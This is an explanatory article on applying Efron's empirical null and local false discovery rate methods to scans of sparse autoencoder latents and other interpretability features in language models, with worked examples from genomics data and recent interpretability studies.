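# Empirical null calibration for scans of interpretability features

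## Scanning thousands of features for links to a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, based on measurements of their internal parts. To find which parts of a language model matter for some behaviour, such as writing faulty code or hedging an answer, researchers often score all of its many thousands of parts for a link to the behaviour and then study the highest scorers. With so many scores, some will be high by chance alone, which is an old problem in statistics.

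Empirical null calibration is one way to work out how many. The statistician Bradley Efron developed it for experiments that compared thousands of genes at once. Normally, a textbook formula gives the spread of scores expected from candidates with no link to the outcome. Efron's method instead estimates that spread from the middling scores in the scan itself, assuming that most of them come from such candidates. No published scan of language-model features appears to have used this method. The case for using it rests on statistical theory, results from genomics, and interpretability studies that calibrated their scores in other ways.

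### The features and the scan

Here, a feature is any internal unit that a researcher scores. The simplest is a neuron, a single number that a layer of the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng give the example of a neuron that fires for Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

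A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that turns the activations at one layer of a model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the non-zero entries. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and many latents each respond to one recognisable thing. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs that turn the 4,096 numbers at each layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B into 32,768 latents, or about 1.05 million over the whole model.

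Researchers also scan the components of circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task. These components include attention heads, which move information between token positions, and edges, which carry one component's output to another.

Tahimic and Cheng, for example, scanned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for latents that indicate whether the code it is about to write will be correct. The model wrote solutions to a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems, and they labelled a solution correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They recorded every latent's activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and dropped latents that fired on more than 2% of a sample of general text. They used half of the problems to choose latents. For each latent, they computed a t-statistic for the difference in activation between correct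 and incorrect solutions, and a second score for the difference in how often it fired.

The ranking ran over all 26 layers, more than 400,000 latents before filtering, and the shortlist had four: the top latent on each score in each direction. The best t-statistics were 5.68 for incorrect code and 5.09 for correct code. As predictors the two winners were modest, each with an AUROC of about 0.6. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

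### From activations to z-values

Scans differ mostly in how they score each latent. The simplest score is m₁ − m₀, where m₁ is the latent's mean activation on prompts that show the behaviour and m₀ is its mean activation on prompts that do not. If activations are recorded only as on or off, this is the difference in firing rates. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, ranks latents by this difference. Its top latent for English fired on 59.9% of slang texts and 7.8% of literal ones.

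A raw difference favours latents whose activations happen to be large. Correlation removes the scale by dividing by the latent's standard deviation s:

r = √(π(1 − π)) · (m₁ − m₀) / s

A linear probe, here a regression of the label on the activation, has the coefficient π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀)/s². For any single latent, the three scores are therefore rescalings of each other, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* But s varies between latents, so the three scores can rank the latents in a dictionary quite differently. In a probe on many latents at once, each coefficient also depends on which other latents are in the regression.

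Rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test use only the order of activations, not their size. The Mann–Whitney statistic amounts to the share of pairs in which the prompt with the behaviour has a higher activation than the prompt without it. SAE latents are zero on most prompts, so most of these pairs are tied, and the test needs a correction for ties.

All of these scores are observational, meaning that they measure how a feature varies with the behaviour across ordinary text. Guo and colleagues show that the scores do not necessarily predict what happens when someone intervenes on the feature.

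To say whether a score is surprising, one needs to know how it would vary if there were no link. The two-sample t-statistic is the standard case. With n₁ and n₀ prompts in the two classes and standard deviations s₁ and s₀,

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

The denominator estimates how much the difference in means would wobble from sample to sample. The textbook chapter *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates* works through a genetic example with the same structure as a feature scan: 6,033 genes, measured in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. If a gene's activity follows one and the same normal distribution in both groups, its t-statistic follows Student's t distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. The chapter then converts each t to a z-value:

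z = Φ⁻¹(F₁₀₀(t))

Here F₁₀₀(t) is the probability that a t-distributed variable with 100 degrees of freedom falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard normal curve with the same probability below it. A t of 3 becomes a z of 2.93. With only 10 degrees of freedom it would become about 2.5, because large t-statistics are more likely to arise by chance in small samples. In a scan with hundreds of prompts the conversion changes little, but it puts every feature on the same scale.

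A null feature has no link to the behaviour, as the test defines that link. For the t-test, a null feature has the same mean activation in both classes. If the theory holds, the z-values of null features follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This distribution is called the theoretical null. For a one-sided test, the p-value is the probability that a null feature would score at least as high as the observed one, which is 1 − Φ(z). A z-value of 3.09 has a p-value of 0.001.

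### Hits by chance, and two corrections

Suppose a scan covers one SAE with 32,768 latents, all of them null. A cutoff of p < 0.001 would let through about 33 of them on average (32,768 × 0.001), and a cutoff of p < 0.05 would let through about 1,638. These averages hold even if the latents are correlated, though correlation makes the count in any one scan less predictable.

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, a latent in this scan needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32,768, about 1.5 in a million, or a z-value of at least 4.67. The correction is valid under any dependence between features, but it is strict. In the prostate data, the z-value cutoff is 4.31, and only four genes pass.

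For Tahimic and Cheng's search over 400,000 latents, the threshold would be about 5.16, so their latent for incorrect code passes and the one for correct code narrowly misses. This result assumes that null scores follow N(0,1), but their formula gives a reason to doubt that. As printed, it computes means and standard deviations over non-zero activations only but divides by the full number of samples. For a latent that fires on a tenth of the samples, this makes the standard error about 3.2 times too small (√10), so null scores would spread about 3.2 times as widely as N(0,1).

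Most people who run a scan can live with some false hits as long as they are a small share of the shortlist. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg built their 1995 procedure around that share. The false discovery proportion is the fraction of null features among those selected in one particular scan. Nobody can observe it, but the procedure controls its expected value, the false discovery rate (FDR). The steps are:

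1. Choose a target rate q and sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with the line i × q/N.
3. Find the largest i at which the p-value is on or below its line, and select that feature and every feature ranked above it.

Here is a constructed example with ten features and q = 0.05.

| Rank i | p-value | i × 0.05/10 | On or below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes |
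| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | no |

The fourth p-value is the last one below its line, so the procedure selects the first four features, including the third, whose p-value is above its line. Bonferroni at 5% would keep two features, and an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would keep six.

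If all N features were null, about N × t of them would have p-values below t. The procedure picks the largest cutoff t at which this expected number of chance hits is no more than a fraction q of the hits actually found. On the prostate data with q = 0.1, it selects the 28 genes with z-values of 3.33 or more.

By Benjamini and Hochberg's theorem, the FDR is p₀q if the p-values of null features are independent, where p₀, the null proportion, is the share of all candidates that are null. One kind of positive dependence also suffices, but even this is doubtful in practice, according to the companion chapter *False Discovery Rate Control*. A version that is valid under any dependence lowers the rejection line, by a factor of 3.93 at the 28th p-value.

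### What recent scans do about it

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) complains that interpretability researchers often report correlations without accounting for the number of comparisons, set arbitrary thresholds, or pick out features that look interpretable. Its remedy compares the real latents with synthetic decoys called knockoffs. Scans from 2025 and 2026 partly support the paper's criticism.

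Several papers only rank latents. *A Universal Vibe?* lists the top ten latents for each language and looks for overlap among the top hundred. *CorrSteer* (2025) correlates each of 10,000 to 100,000 latents with success on a task, then tests the leading candidates by steering (adding a latent's direction to the model's activations) and discards those that do not improve performance. The steering test partly substitutes for a multiple-testing correction, since there is no particular reason to expect a latent that ranked high by chance to improve performance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ranks latents by how differently they activate on test-like and deployment-like prompts, and most of the latents with large differences reflected formatting. A correction for multiple tests would not have removed these latents, because the differences may be real and still have nothing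 to do with a model's awareness of being tested.

Patel and colleagues ran Mann–Whitney tests on every latent in Llama-3.1-8B, using a cutoff of p < 0.05 without correction, which they list as a limitation. They compared uncertain with confident answers, and incorrect with correct ones, keeping latents that were more active in the uncertain or incorrect group. In Llama, 802 latents passed the first comparison, 357 passed the second, and 102 passed both. These counts are far lower than chance would predict if all the latents were testable. If the tests were two-sided, 2.5% of 1.05 million null latents, or about 26,000, should have passed each comparison in the positive direction. Most latents probably fire too rarely at the token in question for the test to detect a difference. The number of testable latents would then be much smaller than the dictionary, and whether the hits exceed chance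 depends on that number. If about 14,000 null latents, 1.4% of the total, were testable, chance alone could produce all 357 hits for incorrectness.

The overlap is also hard to interpret. Both comparisons use the same group of confident, correct answers as their baseline, so a latent that happens to have low activation in that group can pass both tests. On the held-out half of the data, suppressing 55 of the 102 overlapping latents raised accuracy from 61.91% to 63.01%, while suppressing random latents gave 61.96%. This supports the claim about those 55 latents as a set, but not the counts.

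Other studies formally correct for multiple testing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) requires an adjusted p-value below 0.001 and two minimum effect sizes, which exclude differences that are detectable but tiny. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg wherever one table compares several features or languages. This corrects for the rows of the table, but not for any larger pool the features came from. Guo and colleagues apply the same procedure at q = 0.05 within each of eleven tasks, to between 329 and 679 active latents per model. They compute p-values from a normal reference distribution, so the accuracy of the correction depends on how well that distribution fits.

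### Carlson's tests on text

The most developed framework of this kind comes from economics. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE latents to find differences between two sets of texts without deciding in advance what to look for. The method runs each text through a language model with an SAE attached and records a 1 for each latent that fires on any token of the text and a 0 otherwise. It then drops latents that never fire in the dataset and runs a separate hypothesis test on each remaining one.

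Carlson avoids Benjamini–Hochberg because its conditions on dependence are hard to defend for latents, which overlap in complicated ways. The framework instead controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, known as the k-familywise error rate. Bonferroni gives this guarantee for k = 1.

The cutoff comes from a bootstrap, a simulation that reuses the data. Each repetition multiplies each text's deviation from the average row by a random draw from N(0,1). The same draw applies to every latent, so latents that fire together in the data also move together in the simulation. The simulation then sums the results over all texts, scales the sums, and records the k-th largest absolute value. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of the values recorded over 10,000 repetitions.

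The first application reanalyses an experiment on political dissent. Participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and explained in their own words why they thought that person had joined. They were randomly assigned to see a tweet indicating that its writer had joined either before or after reading an article supporting the campaign. The scan covered 1,033 explanations and 12,005 usable latents from Gemma-2-2B. With k = 1, two latents passed, both related to articles, and each fired about 13 percentage points more often in one condition than in the other. With k = 5, eleven passed. The new ones included a latent for prestigious authors or institutions and one for modal verbs of uncertainty, which was the only one of the eleven to differ in the opposite direction.

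The guarantee at k = 5 allows four of the eleven discoveries to be false, and several of the eleven are near-duplicates about articles, so the result is weaker than the count suggests. For comparison, with N(0,1) as the null, Bonferroni applied to Carlson's published t-statistics keeps the same two latents, and Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 keeps at least eight. Carlson's guarantee is also only asymptotic. It needs log⁵(pn)/n to approach zero as the number of latents p and the number of texts n grow, and in this dataset the ratio is about 1,100. Conditions like this are often stricter than necessary, but this one gives no reason to trust the guarantee at a thousand texts.

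The second application uses 503 survey answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by..." to test, for each of 3,915 latents, whether its probability of firing is zero. It yields 818 discoveries. But Carlson had already removed the latents that never fired, and a latent that fires even once has a nonzero probability of firing, so all 3,915 null hypotheses were false. The test identifies latents that fire often enough for their firing probability to be distinguished from zero. This is a reasonable way to summarise what people wrote, but a "discovery" here has little in common with one in the first application.

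### When the null distribution is in doubt

In the dissent experiment, people saw randomly assigned tweets, so a latent with no real link to the outcome should show no difference on average. Most scans of model behaviour are not randomised. Prompts on which a model fails also tend to differ in length, topic and formatting from those on which it succeeds, and the prompts may not be independent. Null scores can then spread more widely than N(0,1) or centre somewhere other than zero.

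Both Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg use p-values, which are computed from an assumed null distribution. *False Discovery Rate Control* reviews the usual objections to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and finds most of them unimportant in practice, but it calls the choice of null crucial. Suppose the null scores in the scan of 32,768 latents have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The cutoff at z = 3.09 would then let through about 290 null latents instead of the expected 33, and the Bonferroni cutoff, which should almost never let through any, would let through about five.

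The extra spread would be impossible to notice in a single test, but a scan produces 32,768 scores. If most of them come from null features, the spread should be visible in the scores, and the null distribution might be estimated from them instead of taken from theory.

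## Estimating the chance that a high score is a false discovery

Benjamini–Hochberg gives an error rate for a whole shortlist, but someone deciding whether to spend a week studying one latent on the list needs to know the chance that this latent is null. A p-value does not give that chance, because it is calculated by assuming that the feature is null. Calculating the chance also requires knowing how common null features are and how often features of any kind score that high. A scan of thousands of features gives information about both, which a single test cannot do. Suppose for now that the scores of null features follow N(0,1).

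### The two-groups model

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, assumes that each feature is null with probability p₀ and informative with probability p₁ = 1 − p₀. The z-values of null features have density f₀(z), and those of informative features have density f₁(z). The density of all the z-values together, called the mixture density, is then

f(z) = p₀f₀(z) + p₁f₁(z)

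Efron assumes p₀ is at least 0.90, because people usually run large scans to find a few interesting candidates among many dull ones.

Now take a narrow interval of width Δ around some score z. A feature is null and lands in the interval with probability p₀f₀(z)Δ. It lands there at all with probability f(z)Δ. Bayes' rule divides the first by the second, and Δ cancels:

fdr(z) = Pr(null | score = z) = p₀f₀(z) / f(z)

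This is the local false discovery rate. The same argument works for all scores of z or higher. If F₀(z) is the probability that a null feature scores at least z, and F(z) is the probability that any feature does, then

Fdr(z) = Pr(null | score ≥ z) = p₀F₀(z) / F(z)

FDR, Fdr(z) and fdr(z) are different quantities. FDR is the expected share of null features among those selected, which Benjamini and Hochberg's theorem bounds. Fdr(z) is the chance that a feature scoring beyond the cutoff z is null, and fdr(z) is the chance that a feature scoring exactly z is null.

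Fdr(z) is the average of fdr over all the features that score z or higher. Since fdr(t)f(t) = p₀f₀(t), integrating fdr(t)f(t) over every t above z gives p₀F₀(z), the numerator of Fdr(z). For low scores, the same formulas apply to the left tail. In the prostate data, 25 genes have z-values of −3.39 or less, and *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) estimates their Fdr at 0.105. Their fdr falls from 0.20 at −3.39 to 0.01 at −4.4, so the weakest genes on this list are about twice as likely to be false discoveries as the overall rate suggests.

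The gap can be larger. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, reanalysed 261 statistically significant results from experiments on nudges, small changes meant to influence people's behaviour. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target kept 202 of them. The estimated share of false discoveries was 0.6% in the stronger half of those 202, 22% in the weaker half, and about 32% close to the cutoff.

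Benjamini–Hochberg bounds Fdr by keeping the ratio of expected chance hits to actual hits at or below q. This ratio estimates Fdr(z) with p₀ set to 1, which makes the estimate slightly too high, by about 7% of its value if the true null proportion is 0.93.

Ranking features by fdr can also give a different order from ranking them by p-value. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, a reply to Efron's article, argues that fdr is the better basis for selection because it accounts for where informative features tend to score. Suppose that 80% of features are null, 18% are informative with z-values centred on −3, and 2% are informative with z-values centred on 6, all with standard deviation 1. A z-value of 3 has a smaller two-sided p-value than one of −2.5, but its fdr is 0.98, compared with 0.18 at −2.5, because hardly any informative features score near 3. Cai recommends sorting features by estimated fdr,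 lowest first, and extending the shortlist as long as its average fdr stays below the target.

### Fitting a curve to all the scores

The numerator of the fdr formula contains p₀ and f₀. The theoretical null gives f₀, and the exact value of p₀ makes little difference when p₀ is close to 1. The denominator f is the density of all the scores, so estimating it doesn't require knowing which features are informative or estimating f₁ separately.

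A histogram of the scores is already a rough estimate of f, but it is jumpy in the tails, where each bar contains only a few features. Lindsey's method, named after the statistician James Lindsey, fits a smooth curve to the bars:

1. Divide the range of scores into K bins of equal width Δ, and count the features in each. Call the count in bin k yₖ and the midpoint of the bin xₖ.
2. Treat yₖ as a Poisson count, the standard model for numbers of events, with mean νₖ = NΔf(xₖ).
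3. Model log νₖ as a polynomial in xₖ, and fit its coefficients by Poisson regression.
4. Divide the fitted counts by NΔ to get the estimate of f.

For the prostate data, Efron used 49 bins of width 0.2 and a degree-seven polynomial. A degree-two polynomial would force f to be a normal curve, and the higher-degree terms allow the tails to take other shapes.

The Poisson model looks odd, because the number of features is fixed and the counts in different bins cannot be truly independent. Gao and Hastie (2021), in *LinCDE*, explain why it works. The aim is to find the coefficients that make the observed scores most likely, subject to the curve having a total area of 1. That area is an integral that usually has no simple formula. If one replaces the integral with a sum over bins, and each score with the midpoint of its bin, the quantity to maximise becomes

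Σ (yₖ log νₖ − νₖ)

plus terms that do not depend on the coefficients. This is exactly what Poisson regression maximises, so ordinary regression software can do the fitting. The bins can be narrow, because the small number of coefficients keeps the curve smooth.

A smooth curve is a reasonable choice because a z-value is roughly a true effect plus normal noise, and the noise smooths out any sharp edges in the distribution of effects. The polynomial is only an approximation, however. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, prove that no distribution of true effects with N(0,1) noise added can produce a density whose logarithm is a polynomial of degree three or more. A degree-seven polynomial also goes to infinity at one end, so the fitted curve is meaningless outside the range of the scores.

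SAE latents that fire on only one or two prompts could cause a different problem. They can take only a few distinct scores, and if many latents share a score, the histogram will have a spike that no smooth curve can follow. Efron's R package locfdr warns users when the fitted curve misses the histogram badly. In *locfdr Vignette*, Efron, Turnbull and Narasimhan (2015) advise users to plot the curve and histogram together, and to have more than about 200 scores.

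### The prostate data

In the prostate data, the middle of the histogram follows N(0,1) closely, so Efron uses the theoretical null, with a null proportion of 0.93 estimated from the central scores. Consider the bin from 3.1 to 3.3. The expected number of null genes in it is the number of genes, times the null proportion, times the width of the bin, times the normal density at its midpoint:

6,033 × 0.93 × 0.2 × φ(3.2) = 2.68

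The bin contains 17 genes, so the estimated fdr is 2.68/17, or about 0.16. Roughly one in six of these genes should be null.

But 17 is a small count, and chance could easily move it by four or so. The smooth curve, which also uses the neighbouring bins, gives an estimate of about 11 genes in this bin and an fdr of 0.24. With a cutoff of 0.2, the genes in this bin would pass if we used the raw count but not if we used the curve.

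The curve gives 51 genes an fdr of 0.2 or less, 26 in the right tail and 25 in the left. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 selects 60, the 28 high-scoring genes mentioned earlier and 32 low-scoring ones. If 7% of the genes are informative, or about 420, the study has enough power to detect only a small fraction of them.

### Choosing a cutoff

Efron admits that the 0.2 cutoff is subjective, but justifies it on the grounds that higher values risk wasting investigators' time on false leads. A feature at the cutoff is four times as likely to be informative as null. These odds are the product of the odds before seeing the score, p₁/p₀, and the Bayes factor f₁(z)/f₀(z), which measures how much more likely the score is from an informative feature than from a null one. If p₀ is 0.9, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the Bayes factor has to be at least 4 × 9 = 36. Efron estimates that the conventional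 threshold for a single test corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3.

The required Bayes factor rises steeply as informative features become rarer. It is 3,996 if only one latent in a thousand is informative. The fdr cutoff stays at 0.2, and the rarity of informative features affects fdr through p₀ and f.

Xiang and colleagues relate the cutoff to how bad a false discovery is compared with missing an informative feature. If it is λ times as bad, selecting a feature has an expected loss of λ × fdr, and leaving it out has an expected loss of 1 − fdr. Selecting it is better when fdr is below 1/(1 + λ), so a cutoff of 0.2 means one false discovery is as bad as four misses. A cutoff of 0.5 could be sensible if the follow-up is a steering test that takes a few minutes, but months of manual circuit analysis would justify a much stricter one.

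The same number would be a poor target for the FDR of the whole list. If a false discovery does four times as much harm as a true one does good, a list that is 20% false is no better than an empty list.

### When one feature is a better bet than the rest

The two-groups model gives every feature the same starting probability of being null, but researchers often know more than that. A latent that earlier work has linked to hedging is a better bet than most in a scan for hedging. If p₀(i) is the prior probability that feature i is null, Efron adjusts its fdr as follows:

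r = [p₀(i) / (1 − p₀(i))] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

fdrᵢ(z) = r × fdr(z) / (1 − (1 − r) × fdr(z))

The formula is simpler in odds form, where it multiplies the odds that the feature is null by r. Suppose the scan gives a feature an fdr of 0.40, with p₀ = 0.9, but this feature had an even chance beforehand of being informative. Its prior odds of being null were 1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so r is 1/9. The odds from the scan fall from 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, to 0.074, and the fdr falls to 0.069, so a feature that missed the cutoff now passes easily. The adjustment can also raise the fdr. With a prior null probability of 0.99, the same feature's fdr would rise to 0.88.

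The prior has to come from evidence outside the scan. If a researcher judged the latent plausible after seeing its high score, the adjustment would count the same evidence twice. Efron suggests giving investigators the fdr of every candidate, including those that miss the cutoff, so that they can apply their own priors.

### Local fdr when nothing about the features is random

The model treats being null as a matter of chance, like the result of a coin toss. In a trained network, though, each latent either has a link to the behaviour or does not. Xiang and colleagues deal with this by defining the local false discovery rate without any prior. If f⁽ⁱ⁾(z) is the density of the score of feature i, then

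lfdr(z) = (sum of f⁽ⁱ⁾(z) over null features) / (sum of f⁽ⁱ⁾(z) over all features)

If all null features have the density f₀, this is the same as Efron's formula, with p₀ now the actual share of features that are null. Repeating the scan on fresh prompts would change only the scores. An fdr of 0.2 at z = 3.4 means that, over many repetitions, a fifth of the features scoring 3.4 would be null.

Xiang and colleagues checked this reading in a simulation with 3,000 independent tests, of which 150 had a true effect. Among tests with an estimated fdr near 25%, about a quarter were null. They also computed each test's q-value, the lowest target rate at which a Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would select it. Among tests with a q-value of 25%, about half were null. A q-value describes all results at least as extreme as the one in question, so reading it as the chance that a single result is false leads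 to overconfidence.

They also prove a guarantee for the weakest feature on a shortlist. Their procedure sorts the N p-values, finds the k that maximizes αk/N minus the k-th smallest p-value, and selects the first k features. The probability that the last feature selected is null is then exactly p₀α, if the p-values of null features are uniform and all the p-values are independent. The p-values of SAE latents are unlikely to be independent.

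### What the estimate depends on

The fdr estimate does not require independent scores. As with chance hits above a cutoff, correlation leaves the expected number of null features in a bin unchanged but makes the actual number less predictable, so the estimate is less precise. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 independent scores, the estimated fdr at z = 3 was 0.12, give or take 0.01, and the true value was 0.12. The standard errors from locfdr assume independence, and Efron and colleagues describe them as a lower bound.

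Dependence between scores can also be useful. In *Inference with approximate local false discovery rates*, Karmakar, Heller and Rosset (2022) gain power by computing each feature's fdr from neighbouring scores as well as its own.

In another simulation, Efron and colleagues compared the estimate with the truth. They generated 2,000 independent scores, 200 of them from informative cases, and locfdr gave 110 of the scores an fdr below 0.2. Four of the 110 (3.6%) were null, and the estimated share was 3.9%. The program had estimated the null distribution from the scores, but the result was very close to the true null, N(0,1).

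Null features can also have different score distributions, some wide and some narrow, as long as f₀ is the correct average over all of them. The estimate then gives the right share of null features at each score, but it assigns the same fdr to every feature with that score. This assumes those features are interchangeable, and the adjustment for prior knowledge is one way to relax that assumption.

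An error in the average null, however, directly changes the numerator. Suppose the null genes in the prostate study had a standard deviation of 1.3, as in the earlier example. The expected number of null genes between 3.1 and 3.3 would then be 16.7 instead of 2.68, and chance would account for practically all of the 17 genes observed there. The observed count and the curve fitted to the histogram would not change, so an analyst using N(0,1) would still report an fdr of 0.16 or 0.24.

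## Fitting the null distribution to the central scores

When null scores do not follow N(0,1), the fdr formula needs a different null density f₀. Efron still uses a normal density, N(δ₀, σ₀²), but estimates its centre δ₀ and width σ₀ from the scan's scores, along with the null proportion p₀.

### The zero assumption

We cannot determine these numbers from the scores without a further assumption. Suppose a histogram has a large hump at 0 and a small one at 3. The small hump could be a group of informative features, but the histogram would look the same if every feature were null and the null distribution had two humps. The two-groups model allows both readings because it places no restriction on f₀ or f₁.

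Efron resolves this by assuming that most of the z-values near 0 come from null features, which he calls the zero assumption. The assumption is plausible if informative features are rare and mostly score far from 0. The central part of the histogram then approximates the null distribution scaled down by p₀.

Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, shows how informative features can distort seemingly simpler estimates of δ₀ and σ₀, such as the median of all the scores and a measure of their overall spread. Suppose 10% of the features are informative and all of them score far to the left. The median of all the scores is then the 4/9 quantile of the null scores, which lies 0.14σ₀ below their true centre. The error in the spread is larger. For a normal distribution, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles is almost exactly the standard deviation, but in this example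 it is 1.21σ₀.

The same paper analyzes 444 z-values from a study of which HIV drugs cause which mutations in the virus. The percentile method estimated σ₀ as 1.47, because the informative cases stretched the tails. Estimating σ₀ from the shape of the central peak gave 1.20.

### Central matching

The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, and central matching relies on this fact. If nearly all the scores near 0 are null, then log f(z) should be close to log[p₀f₀(z)] there, which is

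β₀ + β₁z + β₂z²

with

- β₂ = −1/(2σ₀²)
- β₁ = δ₀/σ₀²
- β₀ = log p₀ − ½[δ₀²/σ₀² + log(2πσ₀²)]

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the whole histogram by Lindsey's method, and take its logarithm.
2. Fit a parabola to the log curve by least squares, using only the bins near the peak.
3. Solve for the three unknowns: σ₀ = 1/√(−2β₂), then δ₀ = β₁σ₀², then p₀ from β₀.

A sharply curved peak means a small σ₀. The null proportion p₀ only moves the parabola up or down, so an error in p₀ cannot affect the other two estimates.

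Efron's main example, which uses different data from the drug study, compares the activity of 7,680 genes in four men with HIV and four without. Efron fitted the parabola to just six bins, with midpoints from −0.6 to 0.4, and got δ₀ = −0.11, σ₀ = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.93. These values correspond to a parabola of about −0.72 − 0.19z − 0.88z². The null scores were therefore less spread out than theory predicts. Forcing δ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1 on the same data gives an impossible p₀ of about 1.2, because the peak is taller and narrower than N(0,1) and the standard curve can reach that height only if more than 100% of the genes are null.

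### The truncated likelihood

The second method works on the scores directly. It takes the zero assumption literally and supposes that no informative feature scores between −x₀ and x₀. Let N₀ be the number of scores inside this interval, out of N in total. A null feature lands inside with probability

H₀ = Φ((x₀ − δ₀)/σ₀) − Φ((−x₀ − δ₀)/σ₀)

and any feature lands inside with probability θ = p₀H₀. The likelihood of the data is then

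[θ^N₀ (1 − θ)^(N − N₀)] × ∏ [φ(zᵢ; δ₀, σ₀) / H₀]

where φ(z; δ₀, σ₀) is the density of N(δ₀, σ₀²) and the product runs over the scores inside the interval.

The first bracket depends only on how many scores fall inside the interval, and it is largest at θ = N₀/N. The product depends on where those scores lie. Dividing by H₀ gives the density of a normal variable known to be inside the interval. Without this division, the missing tails would make the estimate of σ₀ too small. A computer finds the δ₀ and σ₀ that maximise the product, and p₀ is then N₀/(N × H₀). Scores outside the interval affect the fit only through their number, so a latent with a z-value of 5 has the same influence as one with a z-value of 50.

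On the HIV data this gives δ₀ = −0.12, σ₀ = 0.79 and p₀ = 0.96, close to the results of central matching.

Efron compared the two methods on 100 simulated datasets of 1,500 independent scores, 90% of them null with distribution N(0,1). Central matching gave an average σ₀ of 1.02, and the truncated likelihood, with x₀ = 2, gave 1.04. Both estimates varied by about 0.03 between datasets. The estimates of δ₀ were almost twice as variable with central matching. Both methods put p₀ slightly too high, at 0.92 and 0.93, because they counted a few informative scores near 0 as null.

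Each method also has a setting that can change the estimates. The truncated likelihood depends strongly on x₀. Central matching adapts better when the null is far from N(0,1), but it is sensitive to the range of scores in the histogram. In the simulations, cutting the top of the range from 7.4 to 6.1 made the estimates notably worse. Efron's package locfdr uses the truncated likelihood by default and also reports the central matching estimates, so users can easily check whether the two agree.

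### What the choice of null changed

Once δ₀ and σ₀ are known, an analyst can replace each score z with (z − δ₀)/σ₀ and apply Benjamini–Hochberg as usual. In the HIV data, a score of 3 becomes 4.13, and its one-sided p-value falls from 0.001 to 0.00002.

Efron's other main example compares breast tumours from seven women with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and eight with a mutation in BRCA2. The central peak of the scores is much wider than N(0,1), with a σ₀ of 1.58. Under this fitted null, a score of 3 becomes 1.91, with a p-value of 0.03, which is unremarkable among 3,226 genes.

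The table gives the number of discoveries under each null in four of Efron's datasets. The protein data relate 230 peaks in a spectrum to the survival of heart patients.

| Data | Scores | σ₀ | Criterion | Discoveries, theoretical null | Discoveries, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA | 3,226 | 1.58 | FDR 0.10 | 107 | 0 |
| HIV gene activity | 7,680 | 0.75 | FDR 0.10 | 22 | 180 |
| Protein peaks | 230 | 1.29 | fdr below 0.2 | 6 | 1 |
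| HIV drug mutations | 444 | 1.20 | fdr below 0.1 | 53 | 35 |

The BRCA histogram consists entirely of a central peak, so no gene stands out from the rest. The two kinds of tumour may still differ, because a real difference in a few genes could be hidden in the peak. But other researchers had used these data to compare statistical methods, presuming that a better method finds more genes. If the empirical null is right, they may have been rewarding methods for false discoveries.

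None of these datasets labels the truly informative cases, so the counts show how much the choice of null matters but not which null is correct. The evidence for the empirical null is that N(0,1) visibly fails to fit the centre of the histogram, where an adequate null should fit best.

### A constructed scan of 16,384 latents

Suppose a scan scores 16,384 latents, of which 97% are null, and the null scores follow N(0, 1.4²). Two hundred latents have z-values above 4 or below −4. How many of these would we expect to be null?

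With the theoretical null, the chance that a null latent scores beyond ±4 is 2Φ(−4), or 0.000063. The expected number is

16,384 × 0.97 × 0.000063 ≈ 1

With the empirical null, the chance is 2Φ(−4/1.4), or 0.0043, and the expected number is

16,384 × 0.97 × 0.0043 ≈ 68

The estimated share of false discoveries rises from 0.5% to 34%. The researcher would have to raise the cutoff from 4 to 5.6 to expect only one null latent beyond it.

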